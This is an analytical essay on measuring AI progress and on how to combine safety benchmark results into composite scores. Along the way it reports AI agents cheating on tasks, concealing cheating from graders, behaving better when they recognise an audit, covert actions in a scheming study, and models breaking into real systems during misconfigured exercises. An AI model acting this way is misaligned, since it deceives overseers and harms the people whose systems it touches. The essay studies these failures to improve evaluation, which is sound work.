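One measure of AI capability is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half of the time. AXRP's *47* (2026), an interview with the METR researcher David Rein, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works. Anthropic explained this in a passage quoted by Ftrain, and reported that 99.9% of its coding agent's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes.

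METR's measure and Epoch's index both rely on a logistic curve, but Epoch estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' own results, while METR bases difficulty on the time people need. An error in one method wouldn't automatically appear in the other.

In April 2026 Epoch tested whether AI progress had sped up on four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of math questions, and WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. To guard against overfitting, the researchers fitted the curves to early data only, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

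Progress had clearly sped up on the first three measures. Two straight lines fit those measures best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

The three measures that agree all focus on math and programming, where a computer can check the answers. That makes these fields easy to train on with reinforcement learning. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained for as much. This suggests that progress sped up on tasks developers trained for, and perhaps not on others. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change.

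The size of the speed-up is much less certain than its existence. Epoch elsewhere put it at 90% for its index, starting in April 2024, and 40% for METR's horizon, starting that October. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half for recent models, which would be a speed-up of 100%. The 90% figure for Epoch's index also depends on the logistic formula. Under that formula, a rise from 50% to 73% on a test with a given slope is the same gain in ability as a rise from 73% to 88%. A formula that treated the second rise as larger would show more acceleration from the same answers.

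Measured by pretraining loss, the change came much later. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, loss hardly changed, while Epoch's index rose from 126 to 152. Most of that gain must have come from reasoning and other work after pretraining. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, METR found no comparable acceleration in the index, according to 机器之心.

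The sudden drop could be an artifact of OpenAI's test. The company's sample of text is small, and some readers wondered whether a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o had distorted the early part of the curve. Anthropic's figures are a useful check because they come from different text. The loss of Anthropic's models fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. From April to November 2026, it fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, including the latest internal model. That is 2.4 times as fast, so pretraining progress has probably sped up, but the figures don't support a sevenfold speedup across the industry.

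## Composite safety scores

Kaplan wants limits on AI development to depend partly on direct tests of how models behave. These tests measure many things, such as how often a model cheats, obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or helps someone make a weapon. Anyone who combines the results into a composite safety score has to decide whether to allow offsetting, which means letting good behavior on one test make up for bad behavior on another.

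Letting strengths offset weaknesses is often harmless in a score for ability. A buyer may accept a model that is weak in science because it writes excellent code. But few people would call a model moderately safe if it sometimes explains how to culture a pathogen, even if it never insults anyone.

### Three ways to combine four scores

Suppose a model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 on four safety tests, where 1 is perfect. The table shows three ways to combine the scores, and how each combined score changes if one test score improves by 0.1.

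| Formula | Total | If the 0.1 rises to 0.2 | If one 0.9 rises to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Geometric mean | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The arithmetic mean lets high scores fully offset low ones, so a developer can raise the total by working on whichever test is easiest. The minimum allows no offsetting, but it ignores every score except the lowest. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the scores, allows partial offsetting. A rival model that scored 0.65 on all four tests would rank below this one on the arithmetic mean and above it on the other two.

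The minimum is also the most easily distorted by noise. Suppose a model's true score is 80% on each of ten 22-question tests. The standard error on each test is 8.5 points, so the lowest of the ten results will be about 67% on average. An official who reports the lowest of several inflation gauges introduces the same bias. Adding more tests would make the bias worse, even though the model hadn't changed.

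In *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026) use a geometric mean to combine four components into a score that checks whether a model's written reasoning supports its answer to a math problem. The components include whether each step is valid and whether the model gives the same answer on repeated tries. The researchers regard every component as necessary, so the score should go to zero if any one of them does. With three components at 0.9 and the fourth at zero, an arithmetic mean would still be about 0.68. Taking the minimum would give zero, but a single badly calibrated component can then determine the score.

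They also require that a given percentage change in a component always have the same percentage effect on the total. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and component scores sᵢ, only one formula then remains:

total = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × s₃^w₃ × s₄^w₄

The case for the geometric mean depends mostly on the second requirement, and someone who rejects that requirement can choose another formula. Shukla and colleagues plan to test the geometric mean against the arithmetic mean and the minimum, but for now their case for it rests on definitions.

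Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) also use a geometric mean in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine models in three simulated jobs with a moral dilemma, such as whether to stop a chemical leak without a manager's approval. They scored whether a model's choices stayed the same when only the wording changed, moved consistently in one direction as the stakes rose, were predictable, and avoided options that everyone involved considered worse. A model that decided by tossing a coin would be perfectly stable under rewording, which would raise its arithmetic mean, but its zero for predictability would make its geometric mean zero.

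None of the nine models was coherent in all three jobs, and success in one didn't predict success in another. Averaging the three results arithmetically would again let a strong result in one job offset a weak result in another.

A geometric mean also works properly only if higher scores are better. Written as failure rates, the four scores in the example are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their geometric mean is 0.17, which looks better than the arithmetic mean of 0.30. If one of the four rates were zero, the composite would also be zero, a perfect result, even if the model failed the other three tests badly. Lower is safer on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, for example, so an analyst who wanted to limit offsetting there would have to reverse the scale first.

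### The Human Development Index

In 2010, the United Nations changed the formula for its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person into a score for each country. It replaced the arithmetic mean of the three components with the geometric mean so that a high score on one could no longer fully make up for a low score on another. The argument that followed also applies to safety scores.

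The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula gave very little weight to long life in poor countries. The index measured health by how far life expectancy L exceeded 20 years, and income by the logarithm of how many times income per person Y exceeded $163. The extra income that would make up for the loss of one year of life expectancy is then about

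Y × ln(Y / 163) / (L − 20)

The formula in the 2010 report valued a year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, where income was $176 a person and life expectancy was 47 years, and at roughly $4,500 in the United States. Under the old formula, a year of life was worth about 10% of annual income per person in most countries, or $18 in Zimbabwe. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system collapsed could still improve its score if its economy grew slightly.

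Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, replying for the UN office that produces the index, argued that it measures people's capabilities and isn't a formula for welfare, so its trade-offs aren't prices on human life. That is a fair answer to anyone who reads the 50 cents as a moral judgment, but it doesn't help someone who uses the index to track a country's progress, because the score could still rise while people died younger.

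The 50-cent figure depends on Zimbabwe's income being so close to the $163 minimum that a tiny increase produced a large proportional gain in its income component. Later reports lowered the minimum to $100, which would raise the figure to about $3.70.

Geometric safety scores can also let a small gain on one component offset a large loss on another. Shukla and colleagues describe theirs as non-compensatory, but this is strictly true only when a component is zero. If a model's scores change from 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.02 to 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.031, its geometric mean rises slightly, from 0.347 to 0.350, even though one component fell by 0.3 and the weakest rose by only 0.011. The arithmetic mean would have fallen. Ruling out such trade-offs requires a separate minimum for each component.

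### Counting failures by how much harm they do

All three formulas take the component scores as given, but a failure rate can itself combine very different failures. Suppose model A fails in 2% of cases, and every failure is minor, with a harm of 1. Model B fails in only 0.5% of cases, but a fifth of its failures, or 0.1% of cases, are severe, with a harm of 100. Expected harm is the sum of each type's rate times its harm:

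A: 0.02 × 1 = 0.02

B: 0.004 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.104

B fails a quarter as often but does five times as much harm if a severe failure counts as 100 times as bad as a minor one. That weight is a choice, and the ranking depends on it. B would be the safer model if the weight were below 16. People can disagree about the exact weight and still agree on the ranking, because few would consider leaking a hospital's patient records less than 16 times as bad as a rude reply.

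Rare failures are hard to count. If a tester runs 300 trials and sees no severe failure, the true rate could still be about 1%. If each severe failure has a harm of 100, that rate would add 1.0 to expected harm, 50 times model A's total. Model B would show no severe failures in 300 trials about 74% of the time. In those cases, its measured harm would be around 0.004, and it would look five times safer than A.

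Testers can look for severe failures by attacking the model until it fails. This finds dangerous behavior in fewer trials, but the resulting rate measures how well the model resists attack, not how often it fails in ordinary use. Multiplying that rate by a harm weight doesn't give expected harm unless the analyst also knows how often people will attack the model.

Developers have begun to report severity separately. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehavior. The number of flags matters as well as the ratio, because a fall from 20 to 10 could be chance, while a fall from 200 to 100 almost certainly isn't.

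The overall failure rate can fall sharply without reducing expected harm. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers trained the company's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model withheld or distorted information relevant to its task, fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%, but rare, serious failures remained. If the remaining failures were on average more than about 32 times as harmful as the earlier ones, expected harm would have risen.

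### What recent composites contain

In *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2026) tested commercial models in ten areas of safety. The tests ran in May and June 2025 on software from Aymara AI, which Contreras helped develop. The software wrote prompts meant to make a model break a rule, and an AI grader marked each answer safe or unsafe. The mean of the 200 results, one for each model in each area, was 73.2%, below the median of 82.2% because a few areas had very poor results.

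The models did worst on privacy and impersonation, where they averaged 24.3%, compared with 95.7% on misinformation. By the gap formula, including privacy lowered the average across all models by 5.4 points, from 78.7% to 73.2%. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the highest privacy score, 45.5%, and the highest overall score, 86.2%. A reader who saw only its overall score would not know that it gave unsafe answers to more than half of the privacy prompts.

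Ranking the models by their lowest area score instead of their mean changes the order. On the mean, Claude Sonnet 4 came second with 86.0% and xAI's Grok 3 came 13th with 68.7%. But Grok's lowest area score was 40.9% and Sonnet's was 31.8%, so ranking by the minimum would put Grok joint second and Sonnet behind it. Both rankings are fragile. Most areas had about 22 usable prompts, so Grok's minimum was about one prompt below the best minimum, 45.5%. Even for the means, a statistical test that corrected for the number of comparisons found no significant difference between any two models.

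Contreras also counted refusals as safe, which is reasonable when every prompt invites a violation. Only 1.7% of the answers were refusals, but a model that refused everything would have scored 100%, so the composite doesn't measure whether a safe model is also useful.

Reporting a score both with and without some of the data shows how much that data affects the result. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked some questions. With those refusals counted as failures, its overall score fell only to 74.92%, but on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, it dropped from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% and 94th place. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. Safeguards sent other tasks to an older model, which lowered the total to 22.0%. The 22.8% figure is better for judging what Fable 5 can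 do, but a customer who will get the older model's answers on some requests needs the 22.0% figure.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, grades companies instead of models. Its AI Safety Index averages grades in six areas. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, but no company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than people. If the six areas count equally, a company that raised its existential safety grade from a D to an A would gain only half a grade point overall.

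The Yuvion Team's *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba, divides 93 benchmarks into four groups, one of which tests general ability. An average of all 93 would therefore measure general ability as well as safety. The paper's main comparison instead gives separate results for public safety tests, attacks and industrial use. The team's 32-billion-parameter model led in all three, but the team built the attack and industrial tests itself, so the public tests are better evidence.

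### Seventeen hazards and three cheating rates

On December 1, 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which it developed with Nvidia. The announcement gave results by benchmark, without an overall score or weights. One benchmark gives AI agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Another benchmark hides malicious instructions in content that an agent reads. Two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, had the best results on it, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time.

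Combining these two benchmarks into one score requires deciding how much resistance to attack makes up for a tendency to cheat. The right weighting depends on the user. Hidden instructions are a bigger risk for someone whose agent reads email from strangers, and cheating is a bigger risk for someone who accepts an agent's code without checking it.

Even the cheating rate is an average over scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% could mean that it cheats occasionally in all 25 scenarios, or that it cheats nearly every time in one (4% of the scenarios) and never in the others. A company could guard against the second pattern by avoiding that kind of task, but the first would be much harder to avoid.

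Low cheating rates also add up. Gray Swan points out in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that agents get many chances to cheat each day. With 50 independent chances a day, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time would cheat at least once on a third of days, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time would do so on 88% of days.

Opus 5.5 has very different rates on other tests. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that it scored 11% on the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench, the lowest rate on the list. The next lowest was 39%. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10%. In Gray Swan's scenarios, those two models were tied at 4.1%, behind four OpenAI models.

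Sampling error is unlikely to explain rates as far apart as 4%, 11% and 30%. The tests differ in how they tempt models to cheat, and they may define cheating differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A test that also counted exaggerated claims of success would give a higher rate. So a cheating rate describes a model on a particular set of tasks, and people shouldn't compare or average rates from different tests as if they measured the same thing.

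### When a better score doesn't mean better behavior

Running more tests of the same kind reduces the noise in a score, but it doesn't fix an invalid score, which measures something other than what it is meant to measure.

Anthropic's misalignment scores from automated audits, on which lower is better, fall as its models get larger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, as IT之家 reports. These scores may not show that larger models behave better outside the audits. Kaplan cautioned that models had also become more aware of being tested, and a model that recognizes an audit may behave well only during it.

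To measure evaluation awareness, Anthropic has a judge examine evidence from inside the model and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly the model's belief that it is in a test affects what it does. A rating of 6 or more means the belief influenced a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports such ratings in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay criticizes Anthropic for reporting how common the awareness is but giving almost no estimate of how much it changes behavior, or in which direction.

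A rough calculation shows what is missing. Let a be the share of transcripts in which the model acts on its belief that it is in a test. The audit score is then

score = a × (score when aware) + (1 − a) × (score when unaware)

A model's overall score can improve because it is aware of being tested more often, even if its scores when aware and when unaware both stay the same. This is a mix effect. Suppose lower scores are better, and a model scores 2.0 when it is aware of the test and 3.2 when it isn't. If its awareness rate rose from 36% to 43%, its overall score would fall by 0.08, with no change in how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real.

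The actual gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is 0.12. If Fable 5.2 is as aware as Mythos 5.2, awareness would have to improve a model's score by about 1.7 points for this shift alone to explain the whole gap. That is more than three times the difference between the smallest and largest models. The shift therefore more likely explains part of the improvement than all of it, unless awareness also affects the newer model's behavior more strongly.

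Peralice added a line to the start of one cheating test, telling the model that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and covers only one test environment, and being told about a test is different from noticing one. Still, the result suggests that a low cheating rate on an obvious test is weaker evidence for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1.

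Concealment can also distort a score. When peralice first read the runs that an AI grader had marked as cheating, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to be wrong. But the grader was right, because the code used different numbers from the ones the model described. UK AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. If newer models hide cheating better, the measured rate could fall because the monitor misses more cases.

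The best way to check a safety score is to compare it with how the model behaves outside the test. In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that had mistakenly been given internet access. Anthropic concluded in September that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behavior, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. These tests should catch the same behavior if it recurs. But the audits missed it because nobody had thought to test for it, and changing the weights in a composite score could not have fixed that.

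OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects audits to become less reliable as models get better at noticing when developers are testing or training them, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If he is right, safety scores from different years won't be comparable even on the same tests, because an identical score will be weaker evidence that the later model is safe.

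### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also improve because the model has become more capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues calculated a general ability score for dozens of models from ordinary benchmarks and checked how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including those on a widely used test of truthfulness. A developer could therefore present gains in general ability as progress in safety, which they call safetywashing.

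A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate with capability. A model that knows more will repeat fewer false beliefs, which benefits its users. But such a test gives little information about whether safety research is working, since the score would have risen anyway. The same concern may apply to Anthropic's misalignment scores, because they improve with every increase in model size.

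Some safety composites don't have this problem. In Contreras's tests, larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same company in several cases. GPT-4.1 scored 85.5% and GPT-4.1 Nano 85.3%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 78.5%, scored slightly higher than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. These differences are small enough to be noise, but a score that mainly measured ability should have separated the models clearly.

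Researchers can avoid the problem by changing one model's behavior while keeping its ability about the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to raise scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving general ability. Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so a rise from 60% to 80% counts as half.

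The best methods significantly reduced the failures and left ability largely unaffected, so greater ability can't explain the improvement. But the agents were working to raise the benchmark scores, so they could have learned to pass the tests without fixing the behavior. Chen and colleagues therefore also used a benchmark the agents hadn't trained for, audits with longer conversations, and models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains carried over to all three. This is much better evidence of a real change than a higher score on the original tests, although a model that recognizes tests in general could still pass them all.

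### One number or the separate results

Publishing only the separate results lets companies advertise only their best ones. Suppose ten companies have equally safe models, and chance decides who comes first on each of 17 independent benchmarks. Any given company then has an 83% chance of leading at least one. A composite with weights fixed in advance would make it harder for all of them to claim first place. It would also be easier for customers and journalists to follow, which could strengthen the "race to the top" on safety that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the tracker will start.

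The case against a composite is stronger for dangers that are rare and severe. They contribute little to an average unless someone gives them very large weights, and tests often have too few trials to measure them. A company also can't tell from a single score, such as 78, which safeguards are missing, and help with biological weapons, leaks of private data and cheating on code call for different ones.

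Some developers assess the most severe risks separately. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company based its biological safeguards on that judgment. It assessed the risk from automated AI research separately, and the low risk it found there didn't offset the weapons finding.

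A buyer can do much the same by setting a floor for each severe danger and comparing averages only among the models that clear every floor. The floors should allow for sampling error. If the floor for refusing to help with weapons is 95%, a model that refuses 290 of 300 requests scores 96.7%, but its 95% confidence interval goes down to 94.6%, so it needs more testing before the buyer can be confident it clears the floor. The buyer can then average the remaining scores, letting strong ones offset weak ones, with weights that fit the buyer's own use.

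Sometimes a developer has good reason to leave out a result. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full figures from a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 that used scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it was in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent its behavior in a real situation (quoted in Willison, 2025). Withholding the figures was better than including a flattering score in an average. But readers can't check a decision to omit a result they haven't seen, and a company could use the same reason to drop a test that its model failed. Publishing the figure with a warning, and leaving it out of the total, would avoid both problems.
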